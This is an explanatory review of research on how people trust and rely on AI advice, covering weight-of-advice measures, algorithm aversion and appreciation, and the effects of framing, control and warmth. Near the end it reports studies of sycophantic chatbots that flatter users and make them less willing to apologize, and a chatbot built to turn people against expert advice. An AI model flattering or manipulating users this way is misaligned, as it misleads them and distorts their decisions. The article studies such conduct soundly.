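# Human trust in AI advice and instructions, and how quickly people get used to being directed by machines

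## What do trust, reliance and machine direction mean, and how are they measured?

People take advice and instructions from chatbots, navigation apps, diagnostic programs, and the software that assigns shifts and deliveries. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study how readily people accept such direction, when they refuse it, and how their behaviour changes with repetition. The research began with pilots and plant operators who worked with automatic controls, and much of it now deals with artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers count it as a mistake both to follow a machine that is wrong (over-reliance) and to reject one that is right (under-reliance).

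### Trust and reliance

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave 20 doctors 30 synthetic patients each to diagnose. For each patient, the doctor read a list of symptoms and chose one of four conditions. The doctor then saw an AI's diagnosis with a confidence figure and could keep or change the first choice. After learning the correct answer, the doctor rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task.

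That rating measures trust. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable, and most later work uses this definition. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it. The doctor's decision to switch or stay is a behaviour called reliance, which researchers measure by observing people's choices.

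Among the doctors, trust and reliance rose and fell together. When they had at first disagreed with the AI, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. But when their trust was low, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. The AI was a simulation that gave the right answer in about 71% of cases. The doctors were right in 74% without it, so neither always accepting its diagnoses nor always rejecting them made sense.

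Across this experiment and two others with science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between a trust rating and the share of people who then switched to the AI's answer. These figures overstate the link because the researchers pooled all decisions made at the same trust level before calculating the correlations, which hides the variation among individual people and cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' reports of how much they relied on an AI with what each person did. The correlation was 0.425, so the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice.

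Lee and See offer a reason for the gap between trust and reliance. Experience shapes beliefs about a machine, beliefs shape the attitude of trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the machine, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of the social barriers to approaching an expert.

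It also matters which kind of trust a questionnaire measures. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants moved from approval to rejection after an exchange with a conversational AI, whichever version they used. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and not strongly. Even short questionnaires can give meaningful results. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such scales, scores on a three-item version of the Trust in Automation Scale changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, though intending to rely on it is not the same as doing so.

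### From advice to management

Machine direction comes in degrees. The mildest form is advice on request, as when someone asks a chatbot about a rash. An unrequested suggestion is slightly more directive, such as a map app proposing a faster route mid-journey. Both openly leave the choice to the person. An instruction tells the person what to do, as when a headset sends a warehouse worker to the next shelf. The strongest form is algorithmic management, where software assigns, schedules, monitors or disciplines workers.

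Wording can blur the line between advice and instructions. Lee and See describe research in which computers that used the phrase "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Both phrases are still advice if nothing happens to a person who ignores them. An instruction differs from firmly worded advice in who holds the choice and, in practice, in what happens to someone who refuses.

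Measurements of reliance reveal less about trust when people are penalized for refusing. When a patient follows a chatbot's suggestion, that is some evidence that the patient thinks the suggestion is good. A delivery driver may think the dispatch software's route is absurd and follow it anyway to keep the job. Most of the measures below assume a decision-maker who can override the machine, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call a human-in-the-loop. The measures therefore suit advice well, instructions less well, and management hardly at all.

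### Autopilots, ships and paper mills

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching an automatic system on or off. Misuse is relying on a system too much, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a system that could help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for what is left for the human operator to do.

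Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which can outnumber real ones even when an alarm is accurate. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks. In 1,000 checks, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times for nothing. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will also miss the real fault. Designers who consider only the 99% detection rate overlook how rare faults are.

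Lee and See collected cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), likewise starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them.

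As a remedy, Lee and See proposed matching trust to capability, which they call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also defined resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor if, for example, a system's accuracy ranges from 55% to 95% across tasks while a user's trust only moves from 6 to 7 out of 10. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions, so that a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but doubt it on approach.

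A doctor with well-calibrated trust, who correctly believes that an AI is right 71% of the time, may still not know whether it is right about a particular patient. To study whether people can tell when the AI is right, researchers need to observe individual decisions.

### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard experiment comes from research on advice between people, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the procedure. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate alone, sees the advice, and then makes a second estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures how far the advice moved the judge.

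For numerical answers researchers express the movement as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an AI advises 160, and the participant settles on 130. The final answer is 30 sweets above the first guess and the advice is 60 above it, so the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.

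The weight measures how much the advice influenced an estimate, whether or not the estimate became more accurate. With a weight of 0.5, the participant's error fell from 50 to 20 if the jar holds 150 sweets, but rose from 10 to 40 if it holds 90. Averages also need careful interpretation, because a group weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice or that half the group ignored it and half copied it.

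The weight on advice that is best on average can still be calculated if the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither of them tends to estimate too high or too low. If the person's errors have variance $v_p$ and the adviser's have variance $v_a$, a final estimate with weight $w$ on the advice has error variance $(1-w)^2 v_p + w^2 v_a$, which is smallest at $w = v_p/(v_p + v_a)$. The best weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, and 0.8 when the adviser's typical error is half the person's, because the adviser's variance is then a quarter of the person's.

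People usually give less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that people favour their own opinion over the adviser's, that better-informed people discount advice more, and that advice gets less weight the further it is from the person's first estimate. Two experiments can therefore report different weights only because one of them offered more distant advice. Researchers use the term algorithm appreciation when people give advice more weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm aversion when they give it less.

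Schoeffer and colleagues criticize the three-step design because many real decisions have no independent first answer, since the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Asking for a first answer may also anchor people to it, which would make them look more stubborn than they are at work. The alternative is to show the advice at once and record whether people follow or override it. This is closer to many workplaces, but researchers can't tell what each person would have decided alone.

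### Why agreement misleads

For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the machine's. It does not distinguish following the machine from reaching the same answer independently. A radiologist who sees a tumour and then reads that the AI detected it too has agreed with the AI without relying on it.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. Two people, A and B, judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Their first answers are equally good, and neither person changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

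| First answers | Cases | A ends with the AI's answer | B ends with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI right, person wrong | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Agreement with the AI | | 74% | 74% |
| Final accuracy | | 72% | 56% |

A and B have identical agreement rates, and both started at 60% accuracy. A ended at 72%, above the AI's own 70%, a result that researchers call complementarity. The advice made B less accurate.

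Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside the cases in which the person and the AI initially agreed and computed two rates from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was initially wrong switches when the AI is right. For A, this is 18 of 30 cases, or 0.6. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was initially right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong. For A, this is 14 of 20 cases, or 0.7. Perfect reliance would score 1 on both. B scores 0.33 on the first and 0.3 on the second.

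Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who ignores all advice scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, and someone who always follows it scores the reverse. Someone who follows the AI at random, regardless of whether it is right, gets scores that add up to about 1. A's scores add up to 1.3, so A can to some extent tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort 16 hotel reviews each into genuine and fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the group that received plain advice, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. This means participants switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where it could have corrected them and about 28% of the cases where it could have misled them. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two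 measures sum to about 100%, which is close to what random switching would produce. Participants' accuracy, which was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, is consistent with this.

Splitting results by whether the AI was right also helps show whether a new design improves people's judgement or only makes them follow the AI more often. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but the split results don't show that people's judgement improved. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on following did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than wrong, following it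 more often raises the overall score even if people are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

### What researchers still dispute

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments designed to measure appropriate reliance and found three ways of measuring it. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final answer. Ten used the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

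The views differ even on simple cases. Suppose a person is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person keeps their answer. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Excluding it has a drawback, however, because the AI's confirmation may stop a person from catching their own mistake. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

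Even over-reliance has no fixed denominator. Person A in the table ended with the AI's wrong answer in 16 of the 30 cases where the AI was wrong, which is 53% on the traditional measure. In the 20 of those cases where A was initially right, A switched to the AI's answer 6 times, or 30%. The appendix to the review divides the same 6 by all 50 initial disagreements, which gives 12%. (It also inverts the formula for weight of advice, which would turn 0.5 into 2.) The 53% shows what share of machine errors get past a human check. The 30% shows how often the AI misleads a person who was initially right. The 12% is the hardest to compare across experiments, because it falls when the AI is right in more of the disagreements.

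Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most set tasks with one correct answer, but there is often no single correct answer when a chatbot helps someone write a letter or plan a career. Raees and Papangelis also note that most of the experiments measured single encounters, leaving reliance over time largely unexplored.

### Four ways of getting used to a machine

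A driver who has used a navigation app for a year follows it with less hesitation than on the first day, and several different changes could explain this.

The driver may have learned how accurate the app is by comparing its routes and arrival times with what happened on the road. Such learning can lower reliance as easily as raise it. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment could learn this way because they saw the correct diagnosis after every patient.

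Habituation means that people pay less attention and hesitate less as they keep following a machine's directions, whether or not anyone has checked the machine's accuracy. For example, a driver who never tries another route learns nothing about how good the app's routes are, but still stops hesitating.

A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers without a new decision. For example, a driver with a habit of using a navigation app opens it after starting the car, even for the trip to work, when they already know the way.

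Finally, the driver may no longer be able to find the way across town without the app.

A rising rate of following does not show which of these is happening, but other observations can. If the app quietly gets worse, a driver who still compares routes will follow it less, while a habituated driver will keep following it. Time spent looking at alternatives shows whether attention has faded. Opening the app on trips where it is no help shows habit. Measuring lost ability requires taking the app away and watching what the driver can still do.

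Questionnaires can partly measure how dependent people become on AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a Generative AI Dependency Scale, tested in six studies with 1,333 participants, that includes questions about preoccupation with the technology. The review advises keeping its scores separate from measures of trust and reliance. A person can feel dependent on an AI and still be able to do the task without it, or lose that skill without noticing. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance rarely measure this loss of skill.

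## Do people follow a machine's advice as readily as a person's?

From at least the 1970s, psychologists commonly believed that people distrust algorithms (here meaning any fixed procedure that turns data into a prediction), even though algorithms often predict better than people do. Two papers from the 2010s shaped the current dispute, one supporting that view and one challenging it.

### Aversion and appreciation

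People who can use either a human forecaster or a statistical algorithm often choose the human. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human. They also found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

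Suppose a model's sales forecasts miss by 10% on average and a manager's miss by 15%. People who watch the model will see it miss repeatedly, and if they expected perfection, they should trust it less. But they have no reason to prefer the manager, because switching would raise their average error by half.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The participants estimated a quantity from an image, or forecast romantic attraction or the popularity of songs. According to the working paper, *Theory of Machine* (2017), researchers had predicted the opposite result.

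Logg and colleagues found that the effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

### How both results can hold

One difference is that the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues described was strongest after people had watched the algorithm perform, whereas participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen it make mistakes. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) also suggests that seeing results matters. In its three paid experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's more often, but the difference shrank when they could see how their investments were doing along the way. The paper attributes this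 to outcomes distracting people from the quality of a recommendation, since a sensible investment can still lose money in its first month.

The experiments also measured different behaviour. Someone who must choose one forecaster and rates a human slightly above a machine will pick the human every time, so a slight preference will look like outright rejection. When people instead weigh advice they have already been given, a slight preference may make only a slight difference. Comparing the two sources is not enough to cause aversion, since Logg and colleagues found appreciation whether the human and algorithmic advice appeared together or separately. People who have to choose do not always pick the human, either. *In Praise of Computation* found them about equally divided across a range of settings, and a significant number moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it.

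A third difference is whether a study compares the machine's advice with the participant's own opinion or with another person's advice. Yaniv found that people favour their own opinion over a human adviser's, so someone who prefers their own forecast to an algorithm's may be showing ordinary self-confidence. An experiment can show aversion to machines as such only if it compares the machine with a human adviser.

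Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* also relays the suggestion that aversion to algorithms appears when people decide for themselves, whereas Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people. This is hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT investment experiments, where participants had their own earnings at stake and still followed the machine more.

### The same advice under two labels

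Human and machine advice usually differ in content as well as source. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave everyone identical advice and changed only its stated source. They ran four experiments with 94 to 147 people each, and each experiment used one task with 32 items. The tasks were naming the period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in an online comment, and deciding from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year.

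Participants answered on a slider between two options, saw the advice beside a small icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. The advice was really the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts. The researchers told everyone that the source was 80% accurate and gave no feedback, so nobody saw the adviser make an error. The researchers also asked participants whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task.

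| Task | Expected to do better | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI (66.7% of participants) | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Cities | AI (62.0%) | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Incomes | AI (66.0%) | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Sarcasm | Average person (80.0%) | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

People used the advice more often when it was labelled as coming from the source most of them expected to do better. For paintings, cities and incomes, that source was the AI, and people who saw the human label gained less from the same advice. For sarcasm, people used human-labelled advice more often but gained no more from it than from AI-labelled advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this to the advice being wrong on more of the sarcasm items.

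Vodrahalli and colleagues split advice-taking into activation, which is deciding whether to use the advice at all, and integration, which is deciding how far to change the answer. The stated source of the advice affected activation but had little effect on integration. The researchers saw much the same pattern among dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

An average weight of advice combines how many people use the advice with how far they move toward it. Suppose half of all people use advice with an AI label, 40% use the same advice with a human label, and everyone who uses it moves 80% of the way toward it. The average weights are then 0.40 for the AI label and 0.32 for the human label. Nine people in ten would behave the same under either label, even though the averages could be read as showing that everyone gives the AI's advice slightly more weight.

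### ChatGPT against peers and experts

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised February 2026), Fu and Hanaki tested how people respond to real advice from ChatGPT and from other people. Students in a laboratory read fake news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated what proportion of each article a human had written. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or from another student in the same session, and could revise their own.

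People are poor at this kind of task. Fu and Hanaki cite a review of 56 studies in which people detected AI-made fakes with an average accuracy of 55.54%, and 52% for text. Students therefore had little reason to stick to their first answers or to expect much from a fellow student.

The students gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight than their peers'. ChatGPT's estimates were also more accurate, and students who received them improved more. The result is weaker evidence of algorithm appreciation than if students had given the same advice more weight when it was labelled as a machine's, because they may have been responding to the estimates themselves as well as to their source. It is also less worrying, because more accurate advice deserves more weight.

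In an additional experiment by Fu and Hanaki, students relied on linguistic experts more than on peers, and more than other students in that experiment relied on ChatGPT. But students in the main experiment had relied on ChatGPT more than these students relied on the experts. Fu and Hanaki think that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text changed between the two experiments. That is possible, but the two groups of students may also have differed in other ways.

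Fu and Hanaki also applied the two-step model but, unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues, found that the source of the advice and the students' prior beliefs affected both whether students used the advice and how far they moved toward it. When the advice was further from their first answer, students were more likely to revise that answer, but those who did covered a smaller share of the distance. Yaniv's finding that distant advice gets less weight may therefore obscure the fact that people are also more likely to respond to it.

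### The adviser people want and the advice they act on

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes compared people's stated preferences with their behaviour. Their paper in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, described in the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), covers three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants were first asked whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied an investment and decided how much to put in. Each received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could then change the amount. They could win or lose real money.

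In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In one of them, people who trusted AI less more strongly preferred a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, an earlier conference poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), gives figures for two experiments of this design, probably two of the three, with 138 and 578 people. In the smaller one, participants made 32 investments each and moved 43% of the way towards the advice on average. They had marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) through 50 (indifferent) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), and the average was 56.78. That is only a mild preference for human advisers, so it is not very surprising that they listened to the AI.

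In the poster's results, people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser took more of that adviser's advice. This qualifies Antipov's summary that even opponents of AI heed its financial advice about as much as people's.

Musso and Kappes suggest that people's preferences may not match how much advice they take, because only preferences require comparing advisers. For example, suppose Anna moves 60% of the way towards human advice and 50% towards a machine's, while Ben moves 20% towards human advice and 30% towards a machine's. If they have to choose, Anna picks the human and Ben picks the machine, even though Anna follows the machine's advice much more than Ben does.

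The gap was wider in the experiments with ChatGPT and a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's advice more than the professional's, but when one experiment let them choose their adviser, most chose the professional. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* attributes this to uncertainty about what AI can do, which goes away only when people see the actual recommendations. According to Antipov, Musso and Kappes offer another explanation, that people may dislike the technology for reasons that barely affect how they judge a particular piece of advice.

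If uncertainty is the cause, people should start choosing the machine after seeing a few good recommendations, whereas if they dislike the machine, they should keep asking for a human but still follow the machine's advice when given it. Settling this would require repeated choices by the same people, which neither set of experiments included.

Other evidence favours human advisers. University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 3,600 Americans responded to predictions for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI, or both. They preferred the human predictions, although women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate advice,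 from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. Given these results, the equal influence that Musso and Kappes found can't be taken as a general rule, even for financial advice.

People can also prefer human advice because they have faith in human experts, rather than because they doubt machines. In research described in the Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, people preferred human experts to AI, and the preference appeared stronger in health care than in finance. They were more likely to follow a human expert about health than about money, but equally likely to follow an AI about either, so the difference between the two fields came from their view of the human. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports that people found health advice more credible from nurses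 than from AI, but that the nature of the advice often mattered more than its source.

Preferences matter more outside the laboratory, where people choose whom to ask. Musso and Kappes assigned advisers at random, so participants who wanted a human could not avoid the AI. In ordinary life, they might never open a chatbot. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a UK study deliberately limit their AI use. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that Americans still preferred humans to make consequential decisions.

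### Can a survey of trust predict reliance?

What people say about an adviser seems to predict their behaviour better when the question they are asked closely matches the decision they face. In one investment experiment, trust in AI predicted which adviser people wanted but not how much they used the AI's advice. A poster by Musso and Kappes reported that people's intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that beliefs about who was better at a particular task helped explain whether people used advice on that task.

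Srinivasan and Thomason's very high correlations fit this pattern, because the researchers asked people about a particular AI while they were using it, but those figures describe pooled decisions. For individuals, the correlation of 0.425 between reported and actual reliance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a better guide. A general question about trust should predict reliance even less well.

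To see what such a figure is worth, pick two participants at random and guess that the one who reports more reliance really does rely on the AI more. If the two measures jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve extended to two variables) with correlation $r$, the chance of guessing right is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If questionnaire scores have no correlation with how much people rely on a machine, the higher scorer of any two people has a 50% chance of being the one who relies on it more. The chance is 64% at a correlation of 0.425 and about 80% at 0.8. A hospital that used a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.425 to find the doctors who rely most on a diagnostic program would therefore rank more than a third of pairs of doctors in the wrong order. It still wouldn't know which of those doctors relied on the program when the program was wrong.

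## What makes people accept a machine's guidance sooner or later?

People's general attitudes to machines poorly predict whether they will follow a machine's guidance. Researchers have therefore run experiments that change one feature of the situation at a time, such as the task, the machine's manner or how much control people keep over the result.

The experiments below mostly show how a feature changes the level of reliance on a machine, not how soon people accept it. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another follow a machine in the first week. If both groups reach 80% by the tenth week, they differed only in speed, but if they stay at 60% and 20%, they differ in level. Researchers would have to follow both groups past the first week to know which had happened, and nearly all these experiments took place in a single session.

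### Numbers and feelings

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argue in *Let the Machine Decide* (2019) that people think machines are capable of logic but not of emotion or intuition. If so, people should accept a machine's guidance more readily for tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts than for ones that seem to depend on feeling.

One of their tests used Facebook ads for dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, the click rate was 2.1% for the person's ad and 0.5% for the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. The gap for dating is large, but a click shows interest in an adviser, not willingness to follow the advice. Facebook's software also influences who sees an ad, so the two dating ads may have reached different kinds of people.

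Another experiment gives better evidence because it changed only the description of the task. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. The average reliance score was 0.41 after the numerical description and 0.22 after the emotional one. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes the same approach in advertising, where a dating ad that recommended choosing a partner with objective data drew more clicks to the algorithm than a neutral ad did. Proof of good performance is less effective. Castelo and colleagues found that even people who had seen evidence that an algorithm beat human judgement were less likely to believe it when the task seemed subjective.

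*Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) tested whether a human or an AI would influence people more. The 156 participants saw pictures of 138 to 288 white dots for seven seconds each, too briefly to count them, and estimated the number. They then saw the pictures again, each followed by one estimate from "a human being" and one from an AI. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low, and the researchers varied which source gave which. Participants' final answers were closer to the AI's, differing from them by an average of 26% of the participant's own estimate, compared with 31% for the human's. Although the two sources were equally wrong, 121 participants thought the AI was more accurate.

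The preference reversed, but only slightly, when 102 other people judged which of two concepts better fitted an evocative picture from a card game. On a scale ten points long, with the human's concept at one end and the AI's at the other, the average answer was about a quarter of a point from the middle, on the human's side.

### A small amount of control

People who know that an algorithm makes mistakes often refuse to commit to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its output. In a laboratory, 288 people forecast how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They were told that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own,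 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule half of its forecasts.

People seem to have wanted some say in the model's result, however small. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its result, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. It is unlikely that they wanted to fix the model's errors, because those averaged 17.5 percentiles, and people with the 2-percentile limit made adjustments of only 1.33 on average.

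People want to be able to adjust another person's forecasts as well as a machine's. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%. It also raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

Control also made people more accurate, because it led them to use a model that forecast better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues found that too much control undid part of this gain. In their third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who chose to rely on themselves. The model alone was off by 18.2. A tight limit suits this task because the participants had no information that the model lacked. But a manager who has just heard that a big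 customer is leaving may need to change a sales forecast by far more.

### Warmth, shared values and flattery

*Personalized to Persuade* tested whether warmth and personalization make people more likely to follow a chatbot against expert advice. The 407 participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. The warm version added praise and emojis. The personalized version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

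The plain version was the most persuasive. Participants' confidence in the experts, rated from 0 to 100, fell about 7 points less when the chatbot was only warm or only personalized. A chatbot that was both warm and personalized did about as well as the plain one. The versions did not differ detectably in how many people turned against the experts' budget, and neither warmth nor personalization detectably changed trust. The paper suggests that emojis may have made the chatbot look less competent, and that analogies about hobbies may have diluted arguments about floods. Participants also rated the plain chatbot as fairly warm, which may have left little room for improvement.

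Other experiments suggest that people follow a machine more because they think it competent than because they find it kind. For a student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su showed 227 people a chatbot's advice to a fictional woman. Supportive wording raised emotional trust, but this trust predicted following the advice only when the woman faced little risk. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the better predictor throughout. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026), 397 people used AI support to choose partners for joint tasks. Belief in the AI's intellectual ability predicted reliance, while belief in its social ability played a part only when the task depended on the partner's trustworthiness.

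A machine can also be friendly in a deeper way, by sharing a person's values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One recommended the option the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone devoted to family to take a promotion because the money would support the children.

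People most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. It received 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their favoured option, and 29% for the one that matched only their favoured option. People may like a challenge from someone who understands them. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may have picked this adviser because they agreed with it.

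The preference weakened when people considered giving the advisers work. When asked about six new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, people refused to consult any of the advisers in 12% of cases and refused to let any of them act on their behalf in 38%. The tasks were the same for both questions, so the additional refusals came from the greater power the AI would have had. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to act on the advice.

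Flattery also appeals to people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The forum's members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

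In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were more convinced they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a later paper with the same title, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

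Flattery raises trust, but its effect on reliance is harder to measure. A chatbot that tells people they were right confirms what they already thought, so a person who then refuses to apologize might have refused anyway. The random assignment does show that the flattering chatbot changed people's intentions, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone apologized.

The preference for flattery seems to conflict with the preference for an adviser that recommends the opposite option. One likely reason for the difference is that the flattered participants were discussing their own past behaviour, so disagreeing with them meant blaming them. The dilemmas were about choices nobody had made yet, and the adviser that disagreed still endorsed what the person cared about.

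### Should a machine seem human?

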